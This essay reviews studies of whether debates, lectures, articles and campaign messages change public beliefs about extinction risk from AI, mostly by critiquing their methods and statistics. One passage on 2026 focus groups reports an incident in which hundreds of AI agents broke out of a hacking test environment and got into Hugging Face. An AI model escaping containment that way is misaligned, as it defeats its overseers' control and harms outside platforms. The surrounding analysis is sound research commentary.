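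The declared winner may not be the more persuasive side. In six of the same 88 debates, the official loser won over a larger share of both the undecided voters and its opponents. In a 2018 debate about whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side in favour of the motion converted 44% of its opponents and lost only 26% of its own supporters to them. It still lost the vote because it had started with more than twice as many supporters, so that 26% was more people than the 44% it converted.

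Audience opinion can also shift a lot. Open to Debate reports an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner, and a median of 15.3 points in debates on science and technology. Both are much larger than the Munk swing, but they overstate the effect of the debates. The winner is by definition whichever side gained, so the average would be above zero even if votes changed at random.

One of the large swings came at an earlier New York debate on whether to distrust the promises of artificial intelligence. Vice reported that support for distrust rose from 30% to 59% in the hall, and that its own reporter was among those who switched. People watching online preferred the other side by 87 votes to 57, which shows how much the result depends on whose votes an organiser counts. The speakers mostly argued about jobs and hype, so the vote is weak evidence of how talks affect beliefs about extinction.

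Hanson and Yudkowsky once debated how suddenly AI might become superintelligent. Hanson went from five votes behind to one ahead, but 20 fewer people picked a side at the end than at the beginning, so the missing votes could easily account for the whole change.

Some organisers guard against this better than others. The Soho Forum, a New York debating series, counts only people who vote both times. Its director, Epstein, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people miss one of the votes fairly often. He also says people can cheat by pretending at first to hold the opposite view and then "converting" to their real one. Before one of his debates, a newsletter from one side proposed that supporters do this. Epstein treats any margin below five points as a tie, which covered 14 of his first 60 debates and would also cover the Munk Debate.

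Even an honest and complete vote count would not measure how listeners' beliefs about AI risk changed. The Munk audience had to vote yes or no. A listener who arrived thinking the risk was 2% and left thinking it was 30% might have voted yes both times, because they considered either number a threat. A motion can also combine separate claims. The motion in the Soho Forum (2023) debate that November was that AI threatens humanity's survival and that governments must act. Someone who feared AI but distrusted governments would have had to vote against it, so a swing either way would be hard to interpret.

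Debaters have reasons to exploit these weaknesses. Just after winning a debate vote, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote in Econlib (2020) that the method was deeply flawed. He thought debaters gain votes by making arguments that the audience has rarely heard and that sound good immediately, since arguments that need long explanations lose people. Von Wendt noticed something similar at the Munk Debate. Bengio and Tegmark needed time to explain why a system might pursue goals nobody gave it, whereas Mitchell could remind people that they have always been afraid of new technology. Von Wendt thought her side had the weaker arguments. One reader of his post agreed, while another replied that her side had made the best points.

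By October 2026, Scott Alexander had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about AI, and Pinker had declined because such events seemed confrontational and unlikely to get at the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) joked that he had wanted a debate because duels are illegal, but he agreed with Pinker that debates are unlikely to get at the truth.

The two events differ too much to show that warnings about AI persuade people as long as nobody argues back. The Harvard study measured probabilities in 2026, while the Munk Debate counted yes and no votes in 2023, with different speakers and a faulty second vote. The Munk result is compatible with no net persuasion, and with a good deal of persuasion in both directions. The Harvard study is better evidence in almost every respect, mainly because Kestin and Soares tracked individual people and asked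 them for a probability.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether a talk changes beliefs, a researcher has to decide by lottery who hears it. The researcher could recruit a few thousand adults for "an evening lecture on science and society", without naming the subject, and pay them to come. The researcher would then invite half of them to a talk about existential risk from AI, and the other half to an equally lively talk of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as the deep sea. Because the lottery determined who was in each group, any later difference between the groups beyond ordinary chance would come from the talks.

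The researcher should survey people some weeks before the lecture, through an organisation with no visible link to it, and ask about pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. This would hide the survey's purpose and weaken demand effects. To measure any that remain, the researcher could tell some respondents at random that people usually become more worried after such a talk, and tell others that people usually become less worried. If the hint hardly changes the answers, politeness is unlikely to explain the main result. The researcher should repeat the questions a day after the lecture and six months later, since the Harvard survey could not show whether the rise lasted.

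Some people invited would stay at home, but the analysis has to keep them in their original group. Leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection, because people who attend a lecture on AI may differ from those who attend one on the deep sea. Including them does dilute the measured effect. If only half attend and the talk raises their estimates by six points, the average for everyone invited rises by three.

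This determines how large the experiment has to be. Risk estimates vary a lot, so suppose their standard deviation is 30 points, meaning a typical answer is about that far from the average. By a common rule of thumb, each group then needs about 16 × (30/6)² = 400 people for a good chance of detecting a six-point effect, and 16 × (30/3)² = 1,600 for a three-point effect. Paying people enough that nearly all of them attend could therefore cost less than recruiting four times as many. The researcher would also need several speakers, because an experiment with Soares alone couldn't separate the effect of his argument from the effect of Soares as a speaker.

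Organisers of popular lectures could already run a cheaper version. When more people want tickets than the hall can hold, they could draw names at random and survey both the winners and the losers. Everyone surveyed would already be interested in the subject, so the study would not show how the general public reacts. But it would have the control group that the Harvard result lacked, as long as the losers don't watch the lecture online.

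## Do articles, videos and written arguments change beliefs?

Articles and videos are much easier to test than lectures. Researchers can pay strangers to read something at home, so the sample is not limited to people who already wanted to hear about AI risk, and they can randomly assign what each person reads. More people have taken part in these studies than in studies of talks. But the early studies of articles and videos had no control group, and several were too small to compare one text with another.

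### The Observatory's surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about threats to human survival, began testing media items in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In ten surveys of 50 people each, it showed American and Dutch adults items such as a short Vox article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E". Before and after seeing an item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

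The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. On average, 40% did. The mean estimate rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar rise of 6.4 points for a Harvard audience, although the questions were different and that audience started with far higher estimates.

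In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each.

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in mean estimate (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
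| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys.

Samples of 50 are too small to support most of this ranking. The 95% margin of error for a share near 50% is about 14 percentage points. The true figure could easily be from 38% to 66% for The Economist and from 17% to 43% for a Fox item. The Economist's lead over CNN was two people. Even if all seven items worked equally well, chance alone would put the best and worst about 19 points apart on average, compared with the actual gap of 22.

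When the surveys are combined, about 30% of the 100 people who saw a Fox item became more aware, compared with 49% of the 200 who saw one of the top four items. The difference of about 19 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the Fox items probably did do worse. But trust may not be the reason, since the Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, whereas Yudkowsky's article argued at length for shutting AI development down. Trust in Time also cannot explain why one of its two articles produced the largest rise in the mean estimate and the other produced one of the smallest. Testing the effect of trust properly would require showing people the same article under different publications' names.

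A more basic problem is that people who have just read about AI causing extinction may list it as an extinction risk a few minutes later only because they remember the text. The rise in the estimates is better evidence of changed beliefs, but without a control group nobody can say how much of it came from the argument and how much from being asked twice by people with an obvious interest in the subject.

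The Observatory also compared what the two rounds of participants wrote before they saw any of the media items. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but 12.3% is 178% of 6.9%, so the growth was 78%, or 5.4 percentage points. The media items cannot have caused this rise, and the Observatory plausibly credits news coverage of ChatGPT. It has kept asking the question, counting "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which used a sample of 300 people, found that the share had roughly doubled since April 2023. In a later update, the Observatory wrote that awareness seemed to be rising faster than in the previous two years, but cautioned that it had few data points.

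### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Some researchers skip the first questionnaire and ask readers what effect a text had on them. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One reported experts' concerns, another explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally, another compared superintelligence to adults working for a child, and the last told a story about people gradually losing control. After reading for about three minutes, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about the same share said they had become more supportive of regulation.

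These figures are almost certainly too high as a measure of changed beliefs. Asking readers how a text affected their concern encourages them to report an effect, and some will do so out of politeness. Twenty of the 100 respondents were also Wilson's friends and family, who had been hearing about AI risk from him for months.

The story about gradual loss of control did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, but the differences among the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson nevertheless concluded that the reading had a "moderate impact", citing a Cohen's *f* of 0.228. In this analysis, Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effects. It would be zero even if all four had the same large effect, so it cannot show how much any of them changed readers.

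### An argument about music

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, and Nathan Young found much smaller changes in belief when they tested short arguments on the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by AI Impacts in September 2024, describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. People estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

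In the main round, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, a fifth of what the Observatory had found. The percentages suggest that about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 14 times, so this is only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all.

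The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. A change of a point or two means little because the answer format can also shift estimates.

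Grace and Young included a decoy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, above two real arguments, and third from the top for being compelling, above most of them. One respondent rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

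With about 45 people for each argument, the exact ranking is as unreliable as the Observatory's. Paid respondents may also have skimmed the text and reacted to the introduction's statement that a threat to humanity would follow, so the results are not good grounds for concluding that the public cannot tell a good argument from an irrelevant one. Field used a more natural baseline in his survey of AI experts, who each received one of four readings at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the baseline was a Wired article about the malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

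Many speakers rely on the argument from expert opinion, but it did worst of all in Grace and Young's poll. One reader of their post proposed an explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but the respondents' median estimate was 11% before they read anything, and their mean was 24%. Someone with a higher estimate has a good reason to lower it after learning that experts say 5%. If this is right, a speaker who accurately quotes the 5% median from surveys of AI researchers could reassure part of the audience.

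### Why unanswered objections may backfire

The arguments in the main round had no objections attached. When Grace and Young printed counterarguments underneath, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The sample is small, but if rises and falls were equally likely, the 28 people who changed their estimates would split at least this unevenly only about once in 80 times, so the fall was probably not due to chance. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused it, because Grace and Young added or removed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw them.

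*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the list that the poll grew out of, gives examples of such objections. One argument is that if AI gave people far more power, those who agree about good outcomes today might choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The objections are that human values may be reasonably similar, and that the same argument would count against anything else that gives people power. The list includes no reply to either, so a reader finishes on the reasons for doubt.

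Psychologists have studied this situation for decades using two-sided messages, which mention the opposing arguments as well as their own. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, combined the results of many experiments that compared them with one-sided messages. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises what he found:

- Messages that raised objections and refuted them were more persuasive than one-sided messages. The average correlation was 0.08, across 42 studies.
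- Messages that raised objections and left them unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages. The average correlation was −0.05, across 65 studies.

Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who read the message with refutations accepted it, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided message. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) had found the same ranking across 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness*.

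O'Keefe's distinction could explain why the counterarguments lowered estimates in Grace and Young's poll but the discussion at Harvard did not. Soares answered the objections he heard, while the poll's respondents read objections that nobody answered. However, the reversal in the poll was far larger than O'Keefe's average would predict. This may be because the arguments were only a few lines long, so the objections made up much of what people read, and because the objections came last. The group was also small, so chance may have exaggerated the reversal. The replies to objections may have had little to do with the difference between the poll and the Harvard discussion, since the Harvard audience had chosen to come and spent an hour with a practised speaker.

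One reader of Grace and Young's post called the reversal embarrassing for humanity. That seems misplaced, since a person whose 11% came from films and headlines may reasonably lower it after reading the actual case and finding that the people who compiled it list problems with it. The same reader made a good suggestion, which was to print a reply under each counterargument. This would show whether people object to the argument itself or merely notice that somebody has objected.

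O'Keefe's later work offers communicators less clear advice. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 30 such choices across 1,149 studies. Across all 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, whether or not the two-sided message answered the objections, the average difference was practically zero. They also calculated a range that should contain the results of 95% of similar future studies, which for two-sided messages ran from −0.28 to 0.27. A speaker who adds the other side's arguments could therefore be noticeably more or less persuasive, and the average gives little guidance about which. These figures compare one version of a message with another, so they do not imply that messages in general fail to persuade.

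In the same research, messages that stated their conclusion outright were somewhat more persuasive than those that left the audience to infer it, with a correlation of about 0.10 across 17 studies. This modestly supports Soares's advice to say plainly what one believes, though someone who disagrees with him and puts the risk at 5% could follow the same advice.

The music argument may have succeeded because people answering a quick online poll for pay have little reason to think hard. In many experiments, good arguments beat bad ones by a wider margin when the audience was thinking hard about them, for instance because the subject affected them personally. People who read a whole book about AI risk presumably think harder, so such polls may underestimate how much an argument's quality matters to them.

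### Stories and news articles, assigned by lottery

Two larger experiments used random assignment, but both dealt mostly with dangers short of extinction. In one, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

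Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those with an individual victim. The researchers matched the two versions in length and tone and measured concern before and after, so this comparison is much sounder than the Observatory's ranking of media items. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the larger rise in concern. O'Keefe and Hoeken found only a small average advantage for identifiable victims across 41 earlier studies on other subjects, with a correlation of 0.05.

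This technique is hard to apply to existential risk, which has no victims yet, but the victim need not be real. The most compelling story in the experiment was about an invented victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Ward and her colleagues do not claim that raising concern is good in itself, and they suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have frightened people too much about nuclear power. A story can describe a nerve agent attack vividly without saying how likely one is, and one reader of their post commented that concern is a useful measure only if people come to understand something true about the world.

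The other experiment was published in Science Communication in 2025. Researchers surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in May 2024 and gave them all a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 read nothing more. The others read an invented news article of about 400 words, which covered AI's benefits for 829 people and its risks for 877. Both articles discussed the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. In the optimistic article, AI gave pupils tailored teaching, while in the pessimistic one, pupils stopped learning to write and spent more time with devices than with teachers.

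The pessimistic article had the larger effect. On a seven-point scale, it lowered people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.80 points compared with the control group, while the optimistic article raised them by 0.40. The pessimistic article reduced support for further development by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. It also made people slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. The optimistic article did not reduce support for regulation, although the researchers had expected it to.

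A few minutes' reading can therefore change what people say about AI, at least immediately afterwards. This is the best evidence of its kind, because the groups were large and random assignment rules out most other explanations. However, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip. Removing impatient people from only two of the three groups partly undoes the random assignment, which could bias comparisons with the control group and may help explain why that group was so much larger. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their readers' expectations differed by 1.2 points.

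The experiment still does not show that an argument about existential risk would work as well. Its pessimistic article combined several familiar worries, and nobody can tell which of them affected readers. An earlier American experiment came closer to the subject. Some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message. One sentence is a weak test of an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares take a book to defend, but it is about as much as people read in a headline.

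### Agreement with anonymous quotations

Well-known people make many of the public statements about AI, and their names may affect how audiences receive what they say. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 people whether they agreed with five quotations, with the speakers' names removed. They ran the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that opposes stopping states from regulating AI.

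| Source of the quotation | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must develop moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
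| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hiding the names was sensible, because otherwise Catholics might have agreed with the Pope and Republicans with Hawley out of loyalty. The sample was also far larger than the Observatory's, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But some quotations were easier to agree with than others, since few people would object to moral discernment, while Hawley's sentence contains several disputed claims about who gains and loses from AI.

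Toscano and Stone also measured agreement rather than persuasion. They did not ask what people believed before reading the quotations, or compare their beliefs afterwards with those of people who had read something else. Someone who had distrusted technology companies for years could agree with Hawley without changing their mind. To measure persuasion, Toscano and Stone could have shown each person one quotation, chosen at random, and then asked everyone the same question about AI.

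## Do extinction warnings put people off or distract them from present harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction fail to interest most people, and so can't build the public support that AI safety laws would need. Others think the warnings attract so much attention that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Warnings can't distract people who ignore them, so both criticisms can be right only about different audiences, for instance if most voters ignore the warnings but legislators hold hearings about them.

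### The case against leading with extinction

Some of the people who say extinction warnings don't move the public fear extinction themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could wipe out humanity and want governments to regulate it. They argue that politicians attend to the problems voters rank highly, while lobbyists and officials mostly settle the rest among themselves. The public in the five countries they surveyed ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Extinction warnings had three years of publicity after ChatGPT's release but produced no mass movement, so Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with something else. They attribute the warnings' failure to three habits of mind.

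According to terror management theory, a school of psychology, thinking about their own death makes people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing beliefs and self-image. On this view, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches the eye because it is bold, but it also triggers this defense, which makes most people reject it.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) in five years. Someone who expects each half-year to add as much as the first did will predict an elevenfold increase. Forecasts that AI will soon improve itself depend on this kind of compounding, so they seem unrealistic to listeners who expect linear growth.

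People engage most with what affects their own lives, and a parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. Nobody has experience of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule, so listeners think of films about killer robots and superheroes and treat the danger as fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they borrowed these ideas from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that they apply to warnings about AI. The absence of a mass movement is also weak evidence, because worries about jobs were widely publicized in the same years and didn't produce one either. The point about exponential growth is a stronger objection to forecasts that give dates than to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which doesn't.

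Their own counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they credit with changing public opinion and policy although it too was about mass death. They explain that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with their argument about death, because those viewers could evidently bear to think about dying when the danger seemed real to them.

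### What frightening messages usually do

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This put the typical person who received one further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

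Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger and that it would work, and 0.21 when they didn't. A leaflet on HIV, for example, can add that condoms greatly reduce the risk and are easy to use. Even without such assurance, the messages had a positive effect on average, although some theorists had predicted they would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which appealing to fear reliably backfired.

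Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, since 89 of the samples involved messages that used the word "death". The theory predicts that these messages should work better after a delay, once the first urge to dismiss them has passed, and worse when following them means giving up something that flatters a person's self-image, such as a tan. The researchers found support for neither prediction.

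Tannenbaum and colleagues' data still give some support to Trippenbach and colleagues. Among experiments that measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, and messages that didn't had 0.34. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated these as equal because the margins of error overlap slightly, but that is a strict test for a difference. By the usual calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 50 times. The experiments also differed in subject and method, so the mention of death may not be the reason for the gap. Even if it is, the messages that mentioned death still persuaded people, though less than the other messages did.

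Making a warning more frightening may not help either. In 21 samples that compared strong, moderate and mild versions of a message, the strong version did no better than the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24). A speaker who goes from "AI could cause a disaster" to "everyone dies" may therefore gain nothing, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

These findings may not apply well to warnings about superintelligence, because the messages mostly recommended things people could do to protect themselves, such as flossing or wearing seat belts, and more than half of the samples were university students. Nobody can avoid an AI takeover by changing their own habits. A speaker on AI has to persuade listeners that many people acting together could change what governments do, and that their own call or vote would count. Calum Chace's keynote, as his agencies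 describe it, includes nothing of the kind, so the effect of messages without such reassurance (0.21) is probably a better guide to it than the effect of messages with it (0.43). Yudkowsky and Soares do tell readers to talk, protest and vote, but that will not reassure a reader who thinks a worldwide ban is hopeless. Persuading people to sign a petition should also be easier than persuading them to campaign, because frightening messages had twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something to keep doing (0.21).

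Psychologists still disagree about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old debate in which Kok and colleagues argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

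Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, and asked for their opinions before and after reading. The readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change, which is how many times likelier the answers are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but the questions on testing were different before and after, which may account for some of that change.

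The result was inconclusive on the central question of whether humans could lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues also compared readers' answers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may have come from readers saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, if people reflexively reject reminders of their own death, these readers should have dismissed the articles, and they did not. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did not dismiss what it heard either. Its risk estimates rose overall, although those people had chosen to attend.

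### Eighteen messages in a forced ranking

One piece of direct evidence about AI comes from a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a survey method called MaxDiff, in which each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

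Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages on the other three themes, and existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and second to last in some other groups.

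A simple way to score such a test is to count how often people picked a message as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by how often they saw it. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a jobs message as most compelling 1,225 times and least compelling 525 times, its score would be (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500, or +20%. An extinction message with those counts reversed would score −20%.

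Each question asks people to pick the most and least compelling messages, so the scores of all the messages average about zero, and at least one theme must score below zero unless they all tie. For example, people in one town might all rate four messages, on jobs, children, weapons and extinction, at 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, while people in another town all rate them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Shown the four together, everyone in both towns would pick jobs as most compelling and extinction as least, so jobs would score +100% and extinction −100%. But the extinction message would impress people in the first town more than the jobs message would impress people in the second. A campaigner can use this kind of ranking to choose between messages, but it can't show that any of them fails.

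Like Toscano and Stone's survey of anonymous quotations, the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure a change in belief. The researchers did not ask what people thought before and after reading, and they had no group that read nothing. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the recommendation to use jobs to mobilise voters.

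The study tested enough people but only a few messages, so one bad message could pull down a theme's average. Mental health did poorly mainly because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme would have averaged zero. Three different extinction warnings by another writer might have done better or worse.

The ranking also fits badly with the idea that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in large numbers, ranked above messages about inequality. When focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Within the two most popular themes, messages that stressed the risk did best. These respondents don't seem to have minded messages that were frightening or involved death, and the simplest explanation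 for extinction's low score is that it felt remote.

An average can also hide a minority who care a great deal, and a political movement may need only a few such people in a hundred. Trippenbach and colleagues admit in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the people who now work on AI safety, though they call those people unusual. The survey can't show how many more people like them there are, because it reports how themes rank, not how strongly the keenest respondents felt.

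Trippenbach and colleagues hope to use popular worries to win laws that also guard against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same measures to address more dangerous behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the effort might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares think audiences see through such indirect campaigning. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is also different from checking whether a system hides its goals, and a law on chatbots would not stop anyone building superintelligence. The strategy may therefore suit people who want better testing much more than people who want a ban.

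### The dial tests of summer 2026

A later set of focus groups suggests that catastrophe can seem less remote. PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well its product could hack, in which hundreds of AI agents broke out of the test environment and got into Hugging Face, a major platform for AI developers. The full extent of the incident became known while the research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk.

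Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in late July and in August, with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned dials to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the researchers planned to start with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the credibility they gained to introduce catastrophic risks. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

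One likely reason is that people distrust the messengers. In the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. People may also wonder why an executive who warns about his own product is still building it.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but now as fiction that seemed to be coming true.

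This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and events changed at the same time as the script did. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, so news about it cannot have won them over in advance, but other news about AI that summer may have. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers can't check whether "sizable" is accurate. It could have settled the matter by testing both scripts in the same week and randomly assigning people to hear one of them.

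If its impression is right, Trippenbach and colleagues were correct that people need something concrete, but concluded too quickly that this rules out catastrophe as a subject. They ran their survey in October 2025, before campaigners could point to the Hugging Face incident.

Engagious also found in July that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. A campaigner who wants only these six policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

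### Do headlines about catastrophe crowd out other worries?

The charge that extinction warnings distract people from present harms became common in 2023, after the open letter on extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this is a claim about what individuals worry about, researchers could easily test it by showing some people warnings of catastrophe, showing others nothing, and asking both groups about present harms.

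In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with opening paragraphs on one topic: existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

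They then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| What people judged | Study | Scale | Difference in points | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
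| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
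| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear to succeed by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

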